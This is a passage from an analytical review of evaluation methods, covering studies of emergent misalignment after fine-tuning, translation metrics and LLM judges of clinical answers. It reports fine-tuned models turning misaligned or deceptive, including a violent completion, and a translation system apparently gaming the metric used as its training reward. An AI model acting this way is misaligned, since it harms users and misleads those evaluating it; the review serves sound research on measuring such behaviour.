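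Eight hand-picked questions can show that a behaviour exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. They may also distort comparisons between models. If the questions were chosen based on GPT-4o's answers, they may be worse at revealing the same change in another model.

### Conflicting results on size

Most of the later studies use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method and reported the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues' datasets covered insecure code, number sequences with sinister associations such as 666, and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The financial advice had the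 strongest effect.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often. They fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure or secure code. They then gave each model 240 unfinished sentences and collected three completions of each. One sentence described being betrayed by someone the speaker had trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by ending the friendship after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

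Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code. They ran the experiment with two random seeds and called the effect consistent if it was statistically significant both times. The table shows the seven models that had a significant difference in at least one run or have more than 30 billion parameters. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

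| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met the definition of a consistent effect. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between model size and effect strength was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a model may need more than about 200 billion parameters to show the effect reliably.

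Schreiber and Goldstein also discuss an earlier study by Dickson (2025), which covered only models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein estimate that the study had 49% statistical power, or about an even chance of detecting a real trend.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral-3 changed most, followed by Llama-3.3-70B. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 models changed by nearly the same amount, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 barely changed.

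Some of these differences may have little to do with misalignment. Ministral-3 also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. In Qwen3.8, LoRA could adjust the attention step in only 16 of 64 layers, because the other 48 use a different mechanism, so the fine-tuning may have had less influence on that model.

### The training data changes the answer

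Insecure code seems to be a weak trigger for emergent misalignment in most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025), who found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice in their own experiments, all 12 models became significantly more misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters. The 200-billion-parameter threshold therefore applies at most to insecure code, and it doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues' finding that bad advice can misalign a tiny model.

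The medical result is harder to interpret because some of the 240 sentences concern human safety. A model trained to give reckless advice to patients may only be applying what it learned. To address this, Domingues and colleagues removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. They still found clear changes in small models, such as Gemma-3-4B, so overlap between training and test questions can't be the whole explanation.

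Even with bad advice, larger models may be affected more strongly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiment, the correlation between model size and the effect was 0.90. Chua and colleagues, also using medical data, found a misalignment rate of 0 to 9% in Qwen3-8B and 42% in Qwen3-32B. But when Domingues and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets, the smaller of these two models changed slightly more. They had switched off the models' reasoning mode and used different data and a different test, so it is hard to say which choice reversed the order.

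Schreiber and Goldstein found no emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on insecure code, but the same model had the second-largest average change in the study by Domingues and colleagues. A developer who tested this model only with insecure code could easily conclude that it was safe to fine-tune.

### What counts as misaligned

Studies also disagree because they measure different things. Betley and colleagues reported the share of a fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned, while Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the result for a control model. Suppose 8% of a model's answers are misaligned after training on insecure code and 6% after training on secure code. The first method gives 8%, while the second gives a difference of 2 percentage points, from which a team might conclude that there was no effect.

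A control matters because even harmless training data can produce a few misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on toilet-themed text. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on the aesthetic data and 4.5% after training on the toilet-themed text. These rates can't be compared directly with the 6% for GPT-4o because the models differ. But they show that a rate of about 5% isn't enough evidence to blame harmful content in the training data.

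Domingues and colleagues used a third measure, which divides the increase in a behaviour by the room left for it to increase. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, the change is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

If deception rises from 60% to 77% of answers, the change is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43, whereas the same 17-point rise from 0% gives only 0.17. The models already gave deceptive answers 46 to 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so this measure makes the increase in deception look larger than a plain difference would.

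Another reason to be careful with the deception results is that the test items come from a benchmark called MASK. Gupta and colleagues argue that its use of role-play makes it harder to tell deception from following instructions. A model that becomes more willing to play along with a scenario may therefore appear to have become more deceptive.

The choice of questions can hide a change entirely. After training on insecure code, the models in Domingues and colleagues' study had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, yet their answers to questions about discrimination had changed by 0.18 on the measure above. Across all datasets and models, the rate on the eight questions was a good guide to the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84), but a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. When two fine-tuned models had the same rate on the eight questions,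 they usually differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

### How firm the 2026 correlation is

Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation rests on 13 models, of which only four have 200 billion parameters or more. One of these is GPT-4o, whose size of 200 billion is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published the figure. Without those four, the averages in the paper give a correlation of about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine models. For all 13, the same averages give about 0.79 rather than the published 0.67, so the exact value also seems to depend on the method of calculation. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models drive the result and that differences between model families could be responsible.

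Models of the same size also varied widely. Llama-3.1-70B had an average difference of about 1.5 points, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's was close to zero. DeepSeek-V3.1's average difference was twice that of its base version, which has the same number of parameters but lacks the developer's post-training.

A model's measured size depends on which parameters are counted. The DeepSeek models and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the parameters. Counting only those in use would make these models look much smaller and might change how the models rank by size.

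With two seeds per model, it is hard to tell whether a result reflects the model or chance. DeepSeek-V3.1's result changed by 1.36 points from one seed to the other, which is more than the entire effect in Qwen3-235B. Llama-3.1-70B missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold in its first run, with a p-value of 0.051. A slightly lower value would have made it the third consistent model, and the claim that the effect is consistent only above 200 billion parameters would have been false.

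The amount of training may matter as much as size. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, but its answers to unrelated prompts were not yet significantly worse than the control's. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the skill while avoiding a significant effect. If misalignment develops only after a model has learned the task, a small model that shows no misalignment after 40 steps might still develop it by step 400.

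Schreiber and Goldstein also set the learning rate separately for each model, following rules of thumb. When they cut GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default, the difference from the control fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept almost all of the coding skill. The effect of a relatively high learning rate in some models could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size. Using the same rate for every model, as Domingues and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the best rate changes with a model's width. A better test would be to train each model at several rates and compare the models at the same level of coding skill.

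Early stopping may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it, so that ordinary prompts miss a tendency that other prompts bring out. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two early-stopped models instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, such as being evil or malicious. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the control. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed much closer to its control when told to be evil.

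### The judges and the people who checked them

No person labelled the completions in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 of the same completions as a check. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63, just below the conventional minimum of 0.667, and the two judges' scores differed by 2.27 points on average. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o had average effects larger than that difference. Random disagreements largely cancel out over the 720 completions from each model, but a judge that consistently scores certain kinds of text more harshly can still bias the comparison.

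Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost identical scores when it graded the same completions again, so it is consistent, but it could still be wrong. The 100-completion sample doesn't show whether another judge would have found the same effects. Both judges rated the sampled completions from insecure models as slightly better aligned than those from secure ones. This can't confirm or refute the main result, because Schreiber and Goldstein chose the sample to include similar numbers of low, middle and high scores, and it mixed models with and without the effect. They leave a full repeat with other judges to future work.

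Even if the judges had agreed more with one another, their ratings might still have differed from people's. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 LLM judges with human raters on material in Indian languages. On subjective questions, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58 to 66% as high as the agreement among people. The study didn't cover misalignment, but whether an answer is "aligned with human values" is a subjective question.

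*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies emergent misalignment caused by harmful examples in the prompt rather than by fine-tuning, and checks its judge against people. People labelled 320 outputs without knowing which condition each came from. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with them well (kappa 0.87) and found 85% of the outputs they had marked as misaligned. In a separate audit of 80 outputs, which included borderline cases, an independent rater confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged but found another 20 that it had missed. A judge can therefore agree well with people on average and still miss many misaligned outputs among the difficult cases.

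Domingues and colleagues had one person label 425 responses and used the labels to choose their judges. GPT-4o, one of the candidates, agreed with the labels at a kappa of about 0.63. The sample deliberately included many difficult responses, such as refusals and cases on which earlier judges had disagreed. But with only one annotator, we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed with the first.

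Neither check validates the scores from Claude Haiku 4.5, because the judges, instructions and outputs were different. Schreiber and Goldstein could ask people to label a sample of the completions from their study, then use those labels to check and correct the judge's scores.

The scoring rule affects the reported misalignment rate even when the outputs stay the same. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and different treatments of scores exactly on the threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. That range is wide enough to account for many differences between studies. Comparisons within a study may be safer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar test on about 509,000 scored answers, with five thresholds from 20 to 40. At every threshold, more than 96% of 75 runs showed the same direction of change in misalignment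 after further training. However, GPT-4o produced all of those scores, so the test shows little about how another judge would affect the results.

### Response length and rapid realignment

Several studies had reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. At regular intervals, they asked it each of Betley's eight questions 50 times and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers.

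At first, brief safe training seemed enough to realign a model and protect it against later bad data. The misalignment rate fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers resumed training on the risky data.

Rao and colleagues noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. They made a new version of the dataset in which each safe answer was about as long as its risky counterpart. With this data, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again after recovering.

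The paper doesn't establish how length produced the original result. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 of them provide more training than 40 short ones. The long answers may also have taught the model a cautious, detailed style that carried over to the eight questions. Shortening the answers may have changed their content too, so length may not be the only difference between the two versions.

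The paper's written results are also less clear-cut than its summary. Rao and colleagues still describe a trend towards realignment after the correction, and the clearest change is that the model lost its lasting resistance to the risky data. The main experiment used one model and one subject, although they report similar trends with medical advice, so it doesn't show that realignment is always slow. Nor does it show that emergent misalignment itself is an artefact of length, since the risky data still produced it.

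The length of training answers could also distort a comparison of model sizes. If a large model and a small one learn from answers of different lengths, or if two datasets have the same number of examples but one has longer examples, a difference in results may come from the amount or style of the training text. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided part of this problem by giving every model the same code examples. But their medical and code results come from training on different texts, so the larger effect of medical advice may not be due to its subject alone.

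## Machine translation: errors that professional annotators mark and metrics miss

The studies of emergent misalignment checked their LLM judges against a few hundred human labels at most. Machine translation offers much more evidence. Since 2006, the organisers of an annual competition, now part of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), have collected human ratings of the competing systems' output, and researchers have scored the same output with automated metrics.

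### Word overlap and learned metrics

BLEU, a long-established translation metric, measures how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference translation, usually one written by a person. It uses sequences of one to four words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that match the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100, but one sentence can show its main weakness.

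Suppose the reference is "The bridge is not safe for heavy lorries during the winter months". One system leaves out "not", and another writes "unsafe" instead of "not safe". Both get everything else right.

| | "is safe" (wrong) | "is unsafe" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Two-word sequences | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Three-word sequences | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
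| Four-word sequences | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| BLEU, with a length penalty of 0.91 | 74 | 64 |

The translation that could send a lorry onto a dangerous bridge scores ten points higher than the correct one. The mistake hardly affects the score of a longer text, since a 100-word passage that matched the reference except for a missing "not" would still score about 97.

A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict the ratings of new ones. It usually starts from a pre-trained language model, which helps it treat "unsafe" and "not safe" as equivalent. Some learned metrics, such as XCOMET and MetricX, compare the translation with a reference, while others, such as CometKiwi, need only the source text and the translation. A learned metric may be unreliable for languages or kinds of error that were rare in its training data.

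### Marking and weighting errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework in which human annotators mark the span of text containing each error, then choose its category, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had annotators mark at most five errors per segment (usually about a sentence). A major error received 5 penalty points and a minor one 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerned punctuation. Matters of taste received no points, and a segment too garbled to analyse received 25 in total.

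Suppose a system produces the passage "The bridge is safe for heavy lorries during the winter months . Drivers must make use of the signposted detour." If we treat it as one segment, an annotator might mark three errors.

| Marked span | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is safe", for "is not safe" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| Space before the first full stop | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
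| "make use of" | Style | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

The final score is the average over all annotators. If a second annotator marked the first and last errors, and a third marked only the last, the passage would score (6.1 + 6 + 1)/3, or about 4.4.

Freitag and colleagues tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished between systems. They left out the "critical" severity that many MQM schemes include, because its definition often depends on the context. A reversed safety warning therefore counts for no more than five awkward phrases, so an organization that translates such warnings, such as a highway authority, would probably want different weights.

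### Professionals and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-evaluate translations from WMT's 2020 competition. They took 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 translated from Chinese into English. For each language pair they chose ten sets of translations. People wrote three of the German sets and two of the English sets. Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment. The translators could see the whole document but not which system had produced a translation. Together they produced more than 100,000 annotated segments.

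The researchers also asked other professionals and crowd workers to rate the same translations from 0 to 6. The table compares rankings for some of the translations from Chinese.

| Translation | WMT's crowd workers | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
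| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

WMT's crowd workers rated only one human translation, and they ranked it last of nine. Under MQM, both human translations had fewer error points per segment (3.43 and 3.62) than the best machine translation (5.03).

The raters' lack of expertise may not be the only reason for the difference. WMT's crowd workers compared each translation with a reference instead of the Chinese source, and the organisers had less than one usable rating per segment on average. The 0–6 scale gives a fairer comparison because both groups could see the source and the surrounding text, although there were three professional ratings per segment and one from the crowd. For German, the crowd workers seem to have considered nearly everything good. Their average scores for the ten translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from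 3.32 to 5.16.

Expertise alone didn't guarantee a reliable rating either. WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, yet they ranked one human translation last of ten. Linguists had produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as possible. The MQM annotators ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think that raters without professional training prefer literal translations, and that having to point to a specific error makes it harder to penalise a free one.

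MQM was the standard for judging the other methods, so low agreement with it doesn't by itself show that a method is wrong. But the separate group of professionals using the 0–6 scale produced nearly the same rankings, which is good support for the MQM results. The two methods agreed much less about individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5.

### When a metric is better than a cheap rating

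Almost all the automated metrics agreed better with MQM than WMT's own human ratings did. Freitag and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The metrics' average tau was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for English. WMT's crowd ratings of the English translations correlated negatively with MQM.

For German, BLEU and similar overlap measures averaged 0.68, about the same as the other metrics. The comparison included only seven machine systems, so small differences in the average mean little.

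When the researchers added human translations to the ranking, the metrics' average tau fell sharply, to 0.12 for German and 0.16 for English. The metrics were useful for comparing machine translations with each other, but they largely failed to reflect the biggest difference in the data, the one between machine and human translations.

Metrics were also less reliable for individual segments than for whole systems. Their average tau with MQM on segments was 0.23 for German and 0.30 for English. Averaging over hundreds of segments cancels many random errors, so a metric can rank systems fairly well and still be poor at finding a single sentence where the translation omits a "not".

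### Systems trained on the metrics

Most competitors are now language models. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) describes a competition with eight of them alongside specialised systems and online translation services. Professional annotators used a shorter procedure called Error Span Annotation. They marked each error as major or minor without categorising it, then scored the whole segment from 0 to 100.

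In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure for most of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. They also published an automated ranking, which for most languages combined XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automated ranking for every language pair but one, but people often ranked it lower. The table shows five of the pairs, all translated from English. The human ranks include the human translation as a competitor.

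| Target language | Shy's automated rank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, which probably explains the Arabic result. Metrics that don't account for the target language would probably miss this error. The prompts for the two LLM judges did specify the target language, but the combined ranking still put Shy first. Many Egyptians could presumably read the standard Arabic, so the score of 3.2 may reflect failure to follow the request more than lost meaning.

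Shy's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, using XCOMET and an LLM judge as the reward. The automated ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and LLM judges prompted in a closely related way. A model trained this way can learn habits that raise the score without improving the translation. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may explain the discrepancy. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics.

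A developer can also optimise for a metric without further training. In re-ranking, a system produces many translations of the same text and outputs the one with the highest metric score. Kocmi and colleagues warned in a preliminary report (2025), published before the human evaluation was finished, that their automated ranking might favour such systems.

The evidence doesn't show how much of Shy's lead came from the training reward, because no version was trained without it for comparison. For Maasai, the organisers used only chrF++, a metric based largely on matching characters, because they didn't know whether the learned metrics were reliable for that language. Shy came first in the automated ranking and sixth in the human one, even though Kocmi and colleagues don't mention chrF++ among its training signals.

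Although Shy was optimised for metrics, people ranked it first for ten language pairs among the systems that followed the competition's restrictions on training. The *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* also include Direct Quality Optimization, a method by Uhlig and colleagues that trains a system on a metric's preferences. Human evaluation confirmed that it improved the translations. Training on a metric can therefore help, but it makes a high score on that metric weaker evidence of quality.

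Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs in the human evaluation, although the automated ranking put it first for only one. In ten of those 14 pairs, it did at least as well as the human translation. Human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group for only six, a big change from the 2020 results. Kocmi and colleagues caution that annotators' stylistic preferences could be part of the reason.

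### LLM judges of translation

The automated ranking for 2025 averages the LLM judges' scores with those of the learned metrics, so it doesn't show how well the judges would have done alone. The scores do show that the choice of metric mattered. Kocmi and colleagues divided the scores for each paragraph into ten equal groups, from worst to best. For 24% of paragraph translations, the metrics' placements differed by at least six groups. The two LLM judges agreed more with each other than with XCOMET, but that could mean they missed the same errors.

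Other studies report better results for LLM judges. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to score translations, mark MQM errors and suggest corrections. The models' rankings of whole systems matched human judgements better than the rankings from traditional neural metrics did. The overview of the 2026 evaluation competition, listed in Machine Translate's conference programme *WMT26*, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". These results mainly concern ranking systems, which is easier than finding each error.

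An evaluator entered in the same competition shows why even detailed automated evaluation needs a human check. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that the evaluator gave human translations written from scratch an average rank of 13.3, while translations that people produced by correcting a draft averaged 1.3, the best of any entry. The corrected translations may be more polished, but if the drafts came from machines, the evaluator may also rank text higher when it resembles machine output. Its developers say that only human judgements can settle the question.

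Developers are also looking for better ways to choose among a system's candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports the team's own finding that its re-ranking method, which compares candidates with one another, matched human judgements much better than the usual metric-guided methods.

### The cost and limits of professional annotation

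Professional annotation is slow. For translations into Italian in 2025, annotators spent an average of 101 seconds on each of 7,740 segments, or about 216 hours for one language pair. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable MQM ranking needs about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. A developer comparing hundreds of versions of a model can't do this for each one, so metrics are still necessary for everyday work.

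Professional annotators also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement between MQM annotators of 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is still much higher than with simpler rating methods.

Some annotators are stricter than others. In the Chinese-to-English data, the most lenient professional gave an average of 3.50 error points and the strictest gave 6.27. That gap is wider than the gap between the best human translation and the worst machine translation. A system rated only by the strictest annotator would have looked far worse than it was. Freitag and colleagues avoided this by having each annotator rate all ten translations of each document they were assigned. Newer methods make the comparison more direct. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), for example,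 has annotators evaluate several translations at once.

In the 2025 evaluation, the correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for Chinese, although the annotators were professional translators or linguists. These figures partly depend on how much the systems differ in quality. In Egyptian Arabic, some systems scored above 70 and others below 5, so annotators could easily agree on which were better. Most of the Chinese translations were good, and the differences between them were smaller and harder to judge.

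Kocmi and colleagues also found clear mistakes in the Serbian annotations. Annotators left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. In many segments, they marked every word because the text was in Latin rather than Cyrillic script. A translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents. In the output of one system, UvA-MT, the share of words marked as errors fell from 77% to 15%. Its overall score also fell, from 82 to 65, so the official annotators had marked too many words but may still have scored the translations too generously.

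The researcher also marked passages that were translated especially well. A system called GemTrans had the most, at 5.7% of its words, compared with about 4% for the human translator. But 9.6% of GemTrans's words were in passages marked as errors, many of them grammatical. Ordinary error annotation would count those errors but give GemTrans no credit for its natural phrasing.

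## Clinical answers: when LLM judges approve errors that physicians reject

Someone checking a medical answer often has no source text to compare it with, as they would for a translation, and must test each step against their own knowledge. Suppose an answer correctly diagnoses a blood clot in the lung but adds that a normal oxygen level would have ruled one out. The answer would get full marks if it were graded only on the diagnosis, but the added claim is false, and a doctor who believed it could send a patient home with a clot.

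A correct diagnosis can also be a lucky guess. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the opening words of difficult cases from a medical journal. Given 50 tokens or fewer of a case that typically runs to 1,600, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%. The researchers suspect that common scoring methods credit good guesses as reasoning.

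### Forty rare cases

*CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges notice clinical errors. Clinicians chose 40 published accounts of rare, complicated cases and prepared five versions of each, including the complete account. Level 0 left out only the name of the diagnosis, Level 1 also left out the strongest clue, and Level 2 left out the two strongest clues or made them vague. Level 3 removed or generalised the major clues, such as the patient's age or the timing of symptoms.

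GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, each diagnosed all 200 versions. Both wrote out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns then scored the 400 outputs without knowing which model had written them.

Two people scored each output on seven criteria: diagnostic accuracy, alternatives considered, use of evidence, depth of justification, completeness without clutter, medical soundness and clarity. Each criterion had five possible scores from 0 to 1. The 5,600 scores took about 1,000 hours. The raters' intraclass correlation was 0.802, which usually counts as good. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs rather than from the raters.

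The quality of the models' writing fell much less than their diagnostic accuracy. At Level 3, diagnostic accuracy averaged 0.45, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.88 for clarity. But the masking makes the drop in accuracy hard to interpret. The complete accounts include the diagnosis, while a Level 3 account may not contain enough information for anyone to work it out. The study didn't have physicians diagnose the masked cases for comparison.

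### What the judges passed

Ajmal and colleagues collected 142 outputs that the experts had scored at 0.25 or lower on some criterion. They gave each one to four LLM judges, along with the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. An output passed if the judge scored it at 0.75 or higher.

| Judge | Valid scores | Outputs passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
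| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

GPT-4o-mini passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, not nearly half, as a reader might infer from these figures. However, it passed 97.0% of the outputs that the experts had marked down for their handling of alternative diagnoses. DeepSeek's model was stricter about reasoning, passing only 33.3% of the outputs that failed on it, but it passed every output that the experts had marked down for clarity. Llama passed 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses.

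A judge given the correct diagnosis can catch a wrong one by comparing the two names. Assessing the alternative diagnoses requires knowledge of which diseases could cause the symptoms and which of them a doctor must rule out first.

The test also measures only how often judges approve bad answers. Every output in the set was a failure, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. A fair ranking of the four judges would also need to include how often each one rejects good answers.

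Three of the judges have only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. We therefore can't infer from these results how the strongest judges of 2026 would have done on the same outputs.

### Two wrong answers about one newborn

Ajmal and colleagues print both models' answers to one Level 0 case. A five-day-old boy weighing 1,700 grams had been vomiting since birth and had not passed his first stool. The vomit contained no bile. An X-ray showed a single bubble of gas in the stomach, and a later X-ray showed two bubbles. The correct diagnosis was pyloric atresia, in which the outlet of the stomach is closed. Both models answered duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the small intestine.

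HuatuoGPT sensibly infers from the lack of bile that the blockage lies above the point where bile enters the gut, and mentions pyloric atresia as a possibility. It then claims that surgeons found the blockage in the third portion of the duodenum. Bile enters in the second portion, so a blockage in the third wouldn't keep bile out of the vomit. The explanation contradicts itself, but only a reader who knows the anatomy would notice. Automated judges scored the diagnosis 1.00, but the experts scored it 0.00.

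GPT-4o-mini's answer looks more thorough. It lists five possible diagnoses with arguments for and against them, but omits pyloric atresia. It also calls the baby's abdomen distended while quoting the words "plat abdomen". *Plat* is French for "flat", so the model seems to have reversed a finding.

The right diagnosis appeared somewhere in the reasoning behind 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers and 44 of HuatuoGPT's 100. Ajmal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often consider the right diagnosis but fail to commit to it. That interpretation may be too generous, because the prompt asked for three to five candidates and an automated search counted any mention. Still, a judge that reads the whole output might wrongly give credit for a diagnosis that the model mentioned and then dropped.

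### HealthBench and stronger judges

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) makes the judge's task easier by putting physicians' knowledge into the rubric. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Each health conversation has its own list of physician-written criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. A model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible number of positive points.

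Suppose answers to a question about ibuprofen are graded on three criteria: the correct dose (5 points), a warning about stomach ulcers (8) and advice on when to see a doctor (2). An answer that leaves out only the warning scores 7 out of 15, or 47%. The judge only has to check whether the warning is there, which doesn't require knowing that ibuprofen is risky for people with ulcers. However, an error that no criterion covers doesn't lower the score. If the answer also claimed, falsely, that ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy, it would still score 47%.

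OpenAI compared its model grader with physicians and published physicians' verdicts that other teams can use to do the same. But physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese version of the benchmark, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

The Japanese version also shows that a judge can apply a criterion correctly and still reach a verdict that is wrong for the patient. A machine-translated rubric might require an answer to give another country's emergency number. Hisada and colleagues had physicians adapt the criteria to Japanese practice and compared the results with those from a plain translation. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, but verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from simply grading again.

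Buckley and colleagues tested much stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, against physicians' scores on five clinical tasks. The table compares the best judge on each task with the agreement between physicians.

| Task | Physicians with one another | Best of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
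| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Journal case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

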